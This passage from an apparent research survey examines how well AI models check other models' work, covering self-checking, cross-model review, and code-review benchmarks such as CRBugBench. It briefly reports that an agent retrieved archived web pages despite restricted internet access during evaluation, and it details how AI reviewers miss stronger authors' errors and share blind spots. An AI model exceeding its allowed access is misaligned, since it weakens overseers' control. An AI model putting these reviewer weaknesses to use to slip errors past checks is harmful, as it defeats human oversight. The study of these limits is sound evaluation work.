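| Qwen2 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Filtering roughly tripled the largest model's Sudoku accuracy but did not help the smaller models. Even when a task is easy to check in principle, filtering helps only if the reviewer can check it reliably.

Checking a fact doesn't always take the same knowledge as supplying it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answer before the ability to recognise it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with share prices and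 basketball scores, recognising some values they couldn't recall.

The results differ because Davidson and colleagues supplied wrong answers that the model might never have considered, while in self-checking the model has just produced the wrong answer and so already finds it plausible. Recognition may therefore help a model reject factual mistakes from other sources but not its own. Recognition can also be out of date. After Davidson and colleagues trained a model on a new answer to replace an old one, the model gave the new answer when asked but accepted both as correct.

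*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks, including programming tasks. They accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject wrong ones, and overlook small errors in nearly correct solutions. Explicit criteria for judging the answer improved their accuracy.

Jin and colleagues also got better results by making the check more specific. A model answered the question again without seeing the original answer. If the two answers disagreed, the model identified the smallest visible difference between them, and a fresh instance looked for that detail in the image without knowing either answer. This removed 23.9% of the wrong acceptances but also 12.1% of the correct ones. The narrower question caught some errors that a general request to check the answer had missed, even though the reviewer had the same weights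 as the author throughout.

### Larger models and longer work

Lu and colleagues' models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Two later papers include stronger models, but neither isolates the effect of model family. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among models from other families selected better answers than the author model did on all seven benchmarks, including when the author was the large open model DeepSeek-V3.2. But the panel had the advantage of having several models as well as different training.

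*PROVE* (2026) found that cross-model checking beat self-checking on questions about medical images, with an AUROC of 0.821 against 0.726. The outside reviewer was GPT-5.4, which scored 0.801 when checking its own answers, while the other models scored about 0.65 on theirs. As in Song's study, much of the advantage may come from using a stronger reviewer.

The tasks also differ from most work that people want reviewed. Each question in Lu and colleagues' study has a short final answer that is either right or wrong, whereas a long report or a code change can contain many errors, some of which may not affect the result. Their reviewers had no tools, so they couldn't run a test or look up a date.

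## How problem difficulty and the author's strength affect error detection

A strong author model makes fewer errors for a reviewer to find, and the errors it does make may be harder to spot. The verifier gains that Lu and colleagues reported combine these two effects. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) isolated the second effect by comparing how often reviewers reject wrong answers from weak and strong authors on the same problems.

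Fifteen models each served as both author and reviewer: GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The problems, each with a known final answer, came from 12 benchmarks. They included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 on academic knowledge and 901 in language reasoning, such as deciding whether a conclusion follows from a short text.

### Measuring difficulty

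Each model answered every problem 64 times. A problem's difficulty score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the models, so a high score means an easy problem. The score depends on the models tested, so a problem they found hard may be easy for a current model.

This score requires an answer key, which someone who needs a review usually doesn't have. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tried a substitute, in which the small model Qwen2.5-3B answers a problem K = 8 times. If the j-th distinct answer makes up a share p_j of the eight, then

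estimated difficulty = −Σ p_j log p_j / log K

This is 0 if all eight answers agree, 1 if they all differ, and 1/3 if they split evenly between two answers. The findings about difficulty held with this estimate too.

For the reviews, Zhou and colleagues took eight answers from each author to each problem, four right and four wrong where possible. Like Mahmud, they report separately the share of right answers that a reviewer accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The two shares can differ widely. In *VerifierBench* (2026), programs that 19 models wrote to check the work of AI agents rejected 79–96% of the wrong work but accepted only 21–70% of the correct work. When Zhou and colleagues need a single number, they use balanced accuracy, the average of the two shares. A reviewer that accepts everything scores 50%.

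### Easy and hard problems

In all three subject areas, reviewers accepted a larger share of the right answers as problems became easier. The share of wrong answers they rejected showed no consistent trend.

Reviewers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which explains the first result. On a hard problem, the reviewer's own answer is more likely to be wrong, and the reviewer then rejects a correct one. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, which then holds six balls, two of them the same colour. Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if he picks one of the two matching balls, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B got this right, but GPT-4o rejected the answer because it had calculated 1/5. In a larger sample of GPT-4o's reviews, a judge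 model found that GPT-4o had made such solving mistakes in 39.1% of the cases where it wrongly rejected an answer to a hard problem.

Comparing answers can even do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the reviewer always picks a wrong one, so it rejects every right answer. When the author is also wrong, the two pick the same wrong option half the time, so the reviewer rejects only half of the wrong answers. Balanced accuracy is (0 + 50)/2 = 25%. Zhou and colleagues measured balanced accuracy below 50% on the hard language problems, some of which have three options.

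The second result didn't hold when Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning mode on. Both models rejected more wrong answers as problems became easier. A model that reasons at length may be more likely to solve an easy problem itself before accepting the author's answer.

### Errors by weak and strong authors

To compare authors fairly, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong answer by each author to each problem. Reviewers were much less likely to reject wrong answers from stronger authors. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The pattern appeared in all three subject areas and with nearly all reviewers, including the reasoning models and the much larger Qwen3-235B. Reviewers accepted right answers at a high rate, which rose only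 slightly with the author's strength.

One problem shows how this can happen. Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the solver must find the probability that their sum is even. The sum is even if both choose 2, with probability 1/36, or if both choose an odd prime, with probability 25/36, so the right answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

- Llama 3.1 8B listed all the cases correctly and noted that a 2 and an odd prime give an odd sum. It then added the probability of that case anyway and concluded that the sum is always even.
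- GPT-4o stated at the start that both numbers must be odd, forgetting that both could be 2. Everything after that followed correctly, and it answered 25/36.

Qwen2.5-72B reviewed both solutions. It found the contradiction in Llama's solution, calculated 13/18 and rejected the answer. When it reviewed GPT-4o's solution, it repeated the claim that both numbers must be odd and accepted 25/36. Qwen could solve the problem, but GPT-4o's solution contained no contradiction to prompt it to do so.

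Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini look for obvious faults in the wrong answers of all 15 authors: contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. These faults were rarer in the wrong answers of stronger authors. GPT-4o's mistake began with an omitted case, and omissions are hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that both people and models had more trouble finding missing premises than contradictions or invented facts. Models found 31% of the omissions with a general prompt and 79% with one that described the types of error. With either prompt, they wrongly flagged 20% of sound arguments.

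Two other causes could account for part of the fall from 68% to 17%. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same company, and models tend to accept errors from related models. The answer keys could also be faulty, so some of a strong author's answers that were marked wrong may be right. Neither cause seems likely to explain a pattern this broad, but both make the size of the fall uncertain.

Newer author models show a similar pattern. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had three small models review answers from seven author models, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, with the author's explanation attached. The researchers grouped the answers by whether they were right and whether the reviewer had judged them correctly without the explanation, then averaged the reviewers' accuracy across the four groups. On all five benchmarks, this average tended to be lowest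 for answers from the most accurate authors, and the drop in accuracy was concentrated on wrong answers.

Zhu and colleagues also followed an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3.1, through its training. When reviewers saw explanations the model wrote at an early stage of post-training, they caught 71.7% of the wrong GSM8K answers they had accepted without an explanation. This fell to 60.2% after training on preferred answers had made the model's writing more fluent. However, the reviewers had to judge the explained answers immediately, without reasoning in writing, so they may have relied on the explanation more than a careful reviewer would.

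Fluency is probably not the whole cause, because rewriting the explanations in a simpler or more structured style didn't reliably help reviewers. On mathematics, rewriting them to point out disagreements with other attempts at the same problem raised the score by 2 to 8 points.

### Does a better solver review better?

Averaged over all problems, models that solved more also reviewed better. But the relationship depended on difficulty, as these approximate results for mathematics show.

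| Difficulty score | Weaker solver | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (0.2–0.3) | solves 40%, balanced accuracy 70% | solves 60%, balanced accuracy 70% |
| Medium (0.4–0.5) | solves 50%, balanced accuracy 70% | solves 80%, balanced accuracy 75% |
| Easy (0.9–1.0) | solves nearly 100% | solves nearly 100%, balanced accuracy differs by 10 points |

The weaker solver is Qwen2.5-72B in the first row and Qwen2.5-7B in the last.

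On medium problems, better solvers were steadily better reviewers, but 30 more points of solving ability came with only about five more points of balanced accuracy. On the easiest problems, nearly all the models can solve everything, so solving ability hardly distinguishes them. They still differ as reviewers, perhaps because some overlook a strong author's subtle errors, as Qwen2.5-72B did with the primes.

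On hard problems, better solvers were barely better reviewers. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a threshold effect, in which a reviewer must be able to solve such problems fairly reliably before more ability improves its reviewing. The data show a plateau but not what happens above the supposed threshold, because even the best model solved only about 60% of these problems.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on 31 doctoral-level mathematics problems. The models wrote proofs and reviewed 91 proofs from other runs on the same problems. A verdict counted only if its explanation agreed with that of human experts. The table shows six of the eleven entries.

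| Model | Problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 62% | 53% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 96% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 68% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 99% | 41% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36% | 82% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6% | 96% | 32% |

Better provers rejected more of the invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but tended to accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49). Their combined score was only weakly related to proving ability (0.21). Only the first correlation is significant at the 5% level, which with eleven entries requires an absolute value above about 0.62.

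Part of this pattern may reflect strictness rather than skill, since a stricter reviewer rejects more proofs, both valid and invalid. On Kong and colleagues' full set of 888 proofs, 94 of the 95 false alarms they analysed for GPT-5.5 came from penalising points that the experts considered harmless, such as conventional omissions and notation choices. But strictness can't explain the whole pattern. GLM-5.2 proved slightly fewer problems than Gemini 3.1 Pro and rejected many more invalid proofs, while still accepting 82% of the valid ones.

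Small models can also be better reviewers than their own proofs suggest. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models at checking olympiad-level proofs. The models' average balanced accuracy ranged only from 76.6% to 87.7%. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models, but the rates at which the two groups rejected correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

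Naik and colleagues describe two ways reviewers accept a flawed proof. Some repeat the faulty step as if they had checked it, as Qwen2.5-72B did with the primes. Others supply a missing argument themselves and then treat the proof as complete. When gpt-oss-120b was given 12 more specific prompts, at least one led it to the error in all but a handful of 140 flawed proofs, so the model usually had the mathematical ability to find it. But these prompts were too strict to use on their own, with false-alarm rates of up to 37.3%.

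### Choosing an author and a reviewer

If a reviewer catches more of a weak author's errors, keeping only the answers it accepts should narrow the accuracy gap between weak and strong authors. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o review all 64 answers to each problem and measured the accuracy of those it accepted. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty (scores of 0.7 to 0.8), Google's Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than the larger Gemma2-27B before the review and 2.5 points less accurate afterwards, a 75.7% reduction in the gap. Over all problems in a subject, the gap between two authors usually shrank less, by 30–50%.

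The following example uses Qwen2.5-72B's measured rejection rates of 68% and 17%. The other figures are invented.

| Out of 100 answers | Weaker author | Stronger author |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 60 | 80 |
| Right and accepted | 54 | 76 |
| Wrong and accepted | 13 | 17 |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 81% | 82% |

The gap between the two authors falls from 20 points to about one. If the reviewer rejected 68% of each author's errors, the gap would still fall to 11 points, because the weaker author has more errors to remove. The gap narrows further because the stronger author's errors are harder to detect. The stronger author still supplies 76 usable answers, compared with 54 from the weaker author.

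Pairing a small author with a strong reviewer can therefore save money. On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time alone and 95.4% after filtering by GPT-4o, while GPT-4o was right 95.2% of the time when it solved the problems itself. GPT-4o wrote an average of 193 tokens per review and 482 per solution.

Using a stronger reviewer doesn't always help. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B brought similar gains on the easiest and hardest problems, and when the author was strong. The small model was a good substitute in these cases mainly because neither reviewer helped much, with gains of about 10 points at most. When reviewing the strongest author's answers to language problems, both rejected fewer than half of the wrong ones, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more than GPT-4o.

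### When authors and reviewers improve together

In Zhou and colleagues' data, the author's strength mattered more than the reviewer's. Rejection fell by 51 points between two authors, while reviewers that were much better at solving problems had about five points higher balanced accuracy on medium problems. The models they tested are old, so applying these results to future models is inference. If the pattern continues, reviewers will catch a shrinking share of errors even as both authors and reviewers improve.

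The total number of undetected errors could still fall, but only if authors improve fast enough. If a reviewer accepts 83% of an author's wrong answers instead of 32%, the author has to make less than 39% as many errors for fewer to go undetected. In the example above, the stronger author made half as many errors, and more errors got past the reviewer.

Kong and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism, since the best provers were also among the best at rejecting invalid proofs. But all their reviewers judged the same set of proofs, so that comparison doesn't show how well stronger reviewers catch errors when the authors are stronger too. Stronger authors may also make different kinds of errors. Of GPT-5.5's failed proofs, 44% pursued the wrong goal or misread the problem, compared with 27% for a weaker model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B. A reviewer that misreads the problem in the same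 way would probably accept such a proof.

A reviewer's measured error-detection rate can therefore become inaccurate when the author model changes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that reviewers should be tested on errors made by the author model they will check, not on planted errors or those of other models. Qwen2.5-72B catches about two-thirds of Llama 3.1 8B's errors but about a sixth of Qwen3-32B's, so testing it on the first model's errors would overstate how well it reviews the second.

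## Finding known bugs in pull requests

The history of a software project records many real bugs, along with the changes that introduced them. A project's code is stored in a repository, which keeps every past version. To change the code, a developer edits a copy and opens a pull request, which has a title, a description and a diff (a list of the lines removed and added). Other people comment on particular lines, the developer revises the change, and someone merges it into the shared code.

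The averaging function from earlier could have entered a project through a pull request titled "Average only the last n readings":

```diff
-def recent_mean(values):
-    return sum(values) / len(values)
+def recent_mean(values, n):
+    return sum(values[-n:]) / n
```

Anyone who knows what the function should do can see the wrong division in the diff. The change may also break code outside the diff. If another file still calls `recent_mean(values)` with one argument, that call now crashes, and a reviewer must search the rest of the repository to find this.

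Yang and colleagues built the CRBugBench benchmark from such histories. It has 1,000 review tasks from 98 public repositories and 800 from two very large private ones at one company. They wanted to find out whether software teams are ready for a "lights-off" factory, in which models both write and review the code with little or no human supervision.

### What counts as a correct review

Many earlier benchmarks treat the original human reviewers' comments as the right answer and score a model on how similar its comments are. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. On a pull request to a Telegram library, a human reviewer warned that a check would crash on the input `[1]`, and OpenAI's Codex warned of the same crash in different words. The two comments scored 0 out of 100 for similarity on BLEU-4, which is based on shared sequences of up to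 four words, and 55 on a comparison of numerical representations of their meaning.

The researchers' own benchmark, c-CRAB, tests behaviour instead of wording. They turn each human comment into a test. A coding agent then revises the code according to the model's review, and the review counts as successful if the revised code passes the test. Codex's comment about the crash succeeded by this measure. Four review tools together solved only about 40% of the tasks.

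This method also requires the model to suggest a suitable fix. In another pull request, a human reviewer objected to a text field's length limit and asked for it to be removed. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising it. The test checked for a field with no limit, so the review failed even though Claude Code had found the problem.

Yang and colleagues would reject raw human comments even with better matching, because of the nitpicks and omissions mentioned earlier. Developers accept some trivial comments for social reasons, so even an accepted comment may not point to a bug. CRBugBench therefore counts only bugs that someone confirmed and fixed.

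### From a bug to a review task

Half of the public tasks contain bugs that a human reviewer caught before the merge. Yang and colleagues collected 1.4 million comment threads from 304,601 merged pull requests. They discarded very short comments and those by bots or the change's own author, then sampled up to 90 threads per repository, spread over its history. A language model removed comments that weren't about bugs, such as those on style or naming, and concerns that the developers had explained or declined. This left 865 bugs.

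The other half contain bugs that people discovered after the merge. Here the researchers started from the repairs. They found 57,725 pull requests that looked like fixes and were linked to a reasonably detailed problem report, took a sample, and had a model remove those that didn't fix a bug. They then had to work out which earlier pull request had introduced each bug. For this they used SZZ, a 2005 method named after its three inventors:

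1. Take the lines that the fix deleted or changed.
2. Look up which earlier change last touched each of those lines.
3. Find the pull requests those changes belonged to, and blame the one that accounts for the most lines.

Suppose a later fix replaces `/ n` with `/ min(n, len(values))`. The pull request above was the last to touch that line, so SZZ correctly blames it. But if someone had renamed `values` in the meantime, SZZ would blame the renaming. Yang and colleagues kept the 12 links per repository with the largest share of blamed lines and had Claude Opus 4.8 check whether the blamed change had introduced the bug. Of 1,168 links, 736 passed, so SZZ alone would have produced many faulty tasks. A final check for vague reports left 689.

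The researchers reduced each group to 500 tasks. Three of the 40 bugs failed the hand check described earlier. If that rate holds across the 1,000 public tasks, about 75 have no valid answer, and even a perfect reviewer would score around 92%.

### What the reviewer sees and how the score works

The reviewer in CRBugBench is an agent, a model that can search files and run commands over many steps. It works in a copy of the repository from just before the change, with the earlier history intact and everything later removed. It also receives the pull request's title, description and changes. The changes come from the version the human commented on if the bug was caught in review, or from the merged version if the bug was found later.

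Nobody tells the agent that the change contains a bug. It writes a list of findings, ranked by severity. In the main comparison, every model ran in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool with the tool's standard review prompt and a high reasoning setting if the model had one.

Yang and colleagues restricted internet access because the fixes for public bugs are online, but Claude Opus 5 still retrieved about 25 archived web pages while reviewing a change to the video downloader yt-dlp. An AI-assisted audit of the agents' logs found no cheating.

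The panel of three judge models described earlier (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash) decides whether each finding matches the recorded bug. Recall@k is the share of tasks in which at least one of the first k findings matches. If the first match is third on the list, the review succeeds at k = 3 and k = 5 but fails at k = 1. The value of k represents how many findings a developer is willing to read.

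### Better reviews and longer lists

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the public bugs within its first five findings, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. On average, an Opus 5 review cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes. The table shows averages over the two halves of the public benchmark for six of the ten models.

| Model | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Findings per review |
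|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 63% | 72% | 77% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 55% | 58% | 60% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 54% | 57% | 59% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 37% | 53% | 56% | 58% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 47% | 48% | 48% | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% | 33% | 34% | 2.9 |

The 24-point rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 depends heavily on how many findings each model lists. Counting only the first finding, Opus 5 leads by just six points, 42% to 36%. Opus 4.6 usually stops after two or three findings, so allowing it five or ten hardly changes its score. Opus 5 writes nearly three times as many, and its fourth and fifth findings add almost nine points to its score. Prompting Opus 4.8 for a more comprehensive list also raised its recall within the first five findings by almost six points.

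However, listing more findings isn't enough by itself, since Haiku 4.5 lists more than Opus 4.6 and finds far fewer of the known bugs. Recall at k = 1 can also understate a reviewer's ability, because a pull request may contain another, more serious bug that the reviewer rightly lists first. Opus 5 is probably a better reviewer than Opus 4.6, but for a developer who reads only the top of the list, the difference is probably smaller than the headline figures suggest.

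A longer list of findings also takes longer to read. Over 100 reviews, Opus 5 produces about 400 more findings than Opus 4.6 and catches about 29 more known bugs, or roughly one for every 14 extra findings. Some of the other extra findings may be real bugs that nobody recorded, but CRBugBench doesn't measure precision, so we can't tell how many.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI weighs this trade-off in its own code reviewer. A finding is worth showing if the following value is positive:

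P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug early saves two hours, checking any finding takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. Reading a finding then saves time on average if it has at least a 12% chance of being correct. Only about 7% of Opus 5's extra findings match a known bug, so with these invented figures, the longer list saves time only if enough of the remaining findings are also real bugs.

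A reviewer can write mostly useful comments and still miss most bugs. Pereira and colleagues found that judges rated 78.0% of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. The best systems in the study found about a third. Those systems used older models, such as GPT-5.2, which were given only the diff and the pull request's description and couldn't run code or open other files. Every known defect had got through the original review, so Opus 5's 64.2% on bugs found after the merge is a closer comparison than its overall 71.9%. Even so, Opus 5 can't be ranked directly against these systems because the tools and models differ.

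### Human and agent coverage

Yang and colleagues report that humans alone caught 50% of the bugs, the best agent caught 71.9%, and the two together caught 82.1%. But the human figure comes from the design of the benchmark. Human reviewers caught every bug in one half of the tasks and none in the other half, and the halves are the same size. The combined figure follows from the same split. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that the humans had missed, so

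50% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1%.

A different mix of tasks would change both the human and combined figures. Yang and colleagues say their data contained similar numbers of bugs from before and after the merge, but they capped how many of each kind they took from a repository.

Within five findings, Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs in the half that human reviewers had caught, so replacing those reviewers with it would have let some bugs through. It also found nearly two-thirds of the bugs in the other half, which the reviewers had missed, though some of those may have been easy to find for anyone who looked carefully.

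Adding the two together assumes that people would still find the same bugs after reading the agent's review. A controlled study with expert developers, which Yang and colleagues cite, casts doubt on this. Reviews written by language models redirected the developers' attention and led them to report more minor issues, but didn't help them find a greater number of serious ones or save time.

In Yang and colleagues' statistical comparison, humans did relatively better than agents on maintainability problems and relatively worse on severe bugs and reliability bugs. Task selection could produce this pattern. Reviewers may object to code that will be hard to maintain, but after the merge, users report crashes and seldom report maintainability problems. Maintainability bugs would then be more common among the bugs that humans caught, and crashes more common among those they missed, regardless of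 how good human reviewers are at finding each kind.

### The fall on private code

Four of the strongest models also reviewed the private tasks. Their scores fell by up to 25.5%, probably in percentage points, since Yang and colleagues use the percent sign that way elsewhere. Newer models still did better than older ones.

Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the public ones, and adjusting for this accounted for 20% of the fall. The rest may be partly due to the size of the private repositories, which average more than 100,000 source files compared with about 3,000 for the public ones. Reviewers may also need knowledge of the company's products. In addition, the models can't have seen the private code in training, but they may have seen public bugs along with their fixes. Yang and colleagues don't separate these effects, so some of the public score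 could come from memory.

A company that relies on public results could therefore expect too much from a reviewer of its own code. Yang and colleagues conclude that only narrow, low-stakes pull requests are ready for review without people.

### Which bugs are harder to find

Yang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each feature of a task affects detection when the others stay the same. They report the results as changes in the odds of detection, meaning the chance of finding the bug divided by the chance of missing it. A 60% chance corresponds to odds of 1.5. The last column shows how each feature would change the chance of finding a bug that agents would otherwise find 60% of the time.

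| Feature | Odds multiplied by | A 60% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The bug is visible in the diff | 2.62 | 80% |
| The bug is severe | 1.91 | 74% |
| The change includes one more kind of file, such as tests or settings | 0.80 | 54% |
| The diff is larger by one standard deviation (on a log scale) | 0.59 | 47% |
| The pull request fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | 0.52 | 44% |
| The bug affects usability instead of basic function | 0.45 | 41% |

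Programming language and total repository size had no significant effect. The private repositories are far larger than any in the public set, but this result makes their size a less likely explanation for the lower scores on them.

These are associations, and a language model labelled the bugs for severity and visibility. Its labels agreed only moderately with human labels on a sample of 40 (κ = 0.64 and 0.68), although agreement on severity rose to 0.90 when the researchers merged four levels into two. Yang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that agents do worse on bug-fixing changes because they concentrate on whether the fix works and pay less attention to what else it might break.

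Pereira and colleagues also found that the stronger models caught severe defects more often than medium ones. GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of the severe defects and 27.0% of the medium ones when it criticised and revised its own review. Two smaller open models showed no clear difference.

CRBugBench's result on diff size is better evidence than the much steeper drop in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, where F1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 0.657 on diffs under ten lines to 0.043 on diffs over 150 lines. In that paper, 100 of the 150 samples contained planted bugs in diffs of at most 40 lines, while the real bugs came in diffs with a median of 117 lines, so comparing small diffs with large ones mostly meant comparing planted bugs with real ones. CRBugBench contains only real bugs, so that can't explain its size effect.

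### Where reviews go wrong

Yang and colleagues followed six of the strongest models through three stages of review to see where they fail. The agent opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs, commented on it in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. So in 24% of runs, the agent commented on the right file but didn't identify the bug. Opus 5 did better at the later stages, commenting on the file in 91.9% of runs and identifying the bug in 75%.

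Yang and colleagues conclude that agents fail at diagnosis, not at finding the relevant code. The first figure is weak support for this, because the faulty file is normally one of those that the pull request changed, so almost any review of the change will encounter it. The information needed to recognise the bug may be elsewhere. An agent that reads `recent_mean` but never searches for the old one-argument call has opened the faulty file without finding that information. In many of the failures the researchers examined, recognising the bug required knowledge from outside the diff, such as how the rest of the repository behaved or what an external library did.

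Agents also rarely tested their suspicions. Reading and searching made up 75% of their steps, and running code only 8%. Opus 5 ran code more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (9.7% of steps against 6.9%) and had longer runs, with a median of 35 steps against 17. Running code sometimes exposed bugs that the other models missed. In one task, Opus 5 installed the development tools and built a small test project to prove that the published program lacked a required file.

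In other cases, text that came with the change misled the agents. A pull request to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, included a condition that did not do what the description and a code comment said it should. Every model approved it. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

The Selenium case resembles the review of the prime-number problem described earlier, in which Qwen2.5-72B repeated GPT-4o's false claim and accepted the answer. In both, the reviewer took the author's statement as true without checking it. Hiding the description would remove this source of error, but the reviewer would also lose its best evidence of what the code should do. A reviewer could instead work out what the code does before reading the description and then compare the two. Yang and colleagues didn't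 try either approach.

### When extra context lowers the score

*SWE-PRBench*, published in March 2026, had eight models review 100 pull requests and reports that each scored lower when the prompt included extracts from the changed files. This is surprising because bugs that aren't visible in the diff are harder to find, and seeing more of the surrounding code ought to help.

The reference answers are comments that human reviewers made on the original pull requests. In 40 of the 100 pull requests, the problem was visible in the changed lines. In another 40, the reviewer had to understand the surrounding code in the same file, and in 20 the problem involved other files. Each model reviewed every pull request with three prompts:

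- **Diff only:** a summary of the change and the diff, about 2,000 tokens.
- **File content added:** the same material with relevant functions from the changed files and related files, about 2,200 tokens.
- **Tests added:** all of this with the outlines of relevant tests, about 2,500 tokens.

Given only the diff, the models found 21% to 31% of the problems the humans had raised. The paper gives no detection rates for the other two prompts. Instead it compares a composite score that rises with recall, precision and practical comments, and falls with invented problems and repetition. The table shows this score for four of the eight models.

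| Model | Diff only | File content added | Tests added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 |

All eight models scored lower when file content was added. Both Mistral models recovered slightly on the prompt with the tests, although the paper says all eight declined steadily across the three prompts. The largest losses came on problems that depended on surrounding code, which file content should have made easier. On these, Sonnet fell from 0.22 to 0.10 and DeepSeek from 0.20 to 0.10. On problems visible in the changed lines, Sonnet's score hardly changed (0.18 to 0.19).

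*SWE-PRBench* attributes the losses to "attention dilution", an effect that earlier research found in long prompts. It argues that the model stops concentrating on the changed lines when changed and unchanged code appear in the same stretch of text. The prompts differ by only 500 tokens, so the paper attributes the effect to the kind of material added rather than its length. But the experiment didn't measure attention, and the way the prompts were built suggests other explanations.

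The extracts always came from the version of the file before the change, so the model saw old code next to a diff that replaced some of it. It could easily have reported a problem that the change had removed. The extracts had a budget of 400 to 800 tokens, but adding them lengthened the prompt by only about 200, so something else, possibly part of the diff, may have been cut to make room.

Even the diff-only prompt left out much of the change. It included at most four files and 1,200 tokens of the diff, while the median pull request in the full collection changed six files. A model had little chance of raising a human reviewer's point about a file it couldn't see. The low detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how well these models would review a complete pull request.

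The result is compatible with CRBugBench, because a reviewer can need wider context and still not benefit from extracts that someone else selected. CRBugBench's agents had the whole repository and could look up what they needed to check a particular suspicion. Someone reviewing `recent_mean`, for example, needs to see the code that calls it, which the old version of the function wouldn't show.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI got a similar result when they compared GPT-5 reviewing only the diff with GPT-5 able to explore the repository and run code. On recent changes to popular open-source projects, human evaluators found that the version with tools caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI sells this reviewer, so it has an interest in the result. The comparison also added repository access and code execution together, so it doesn't show how much each helped. A clean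 test would give one current model the same pull requests with the full diff only, with selected extracts, and with free access to the repository.

### Reviewing changes that a model wrote

CRBugBench and *SWE-PRBench* use historical pull requests, so neither directly tests how well a model reviews another model instance's work. CRBugBench's pull requests date from 2015 to 2026, and many predate coding agents. Some recent pull requests in either benchmark may contain code written by a model, but neither reports results by type of author. If models are more likely to accept errors that resemble their own, as the experiments on shorter answers suggest, detection rates could be lower when the same model writes and reviews the code.

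AI agents already review code contributed by AI agents. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) study public pull requests in which one agent contributed the code and one or more agents reviewed it. They call this "closed-loop AI review", although people may have reviewed some of the same changes.

Trębacz and colleagues offer the most direct comparison, because OpenAI's Codex writes and reviews code with the same underlying model. When the reviewer commented on pull requests written entirely by Codex, the comment led to a code change 46% of the time, compared with 53% for pull requests written by people. In a separate test on known issues from OpenAI's own code, GPT-5.1-Codex consistently found a larger share of the issues in human-written code. The gap widened when the reviewer had less time to reason.

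Both differences are in the direction that shared blind spots would produce. But Codex and the human developers worked on different changes, and Codex's bugs may have been harder to find. The known issues also came from human-confirmed comments by an earlier version of the reviewer, so the test leaves out any issues that version missed. Trębacz and colleagues describe the reviewer as similarly effective on both kinds of code.

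*Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) avoids the difference in tasks by having GPT-4o write its own version of a change that developers had already merged. GPT-4o then compares the two versions and turns the differences into a checklist for scoring reviews. For each of five programming languages, there are 450 such cases and 50 correct changes on which the reviewer should make no comment. This tests the review of model-written code, but a checklist item can be a harmless difference, such as another variable name or another valid solution. The checklist may also omit errors that GPT-4o failed to notice in its own code.

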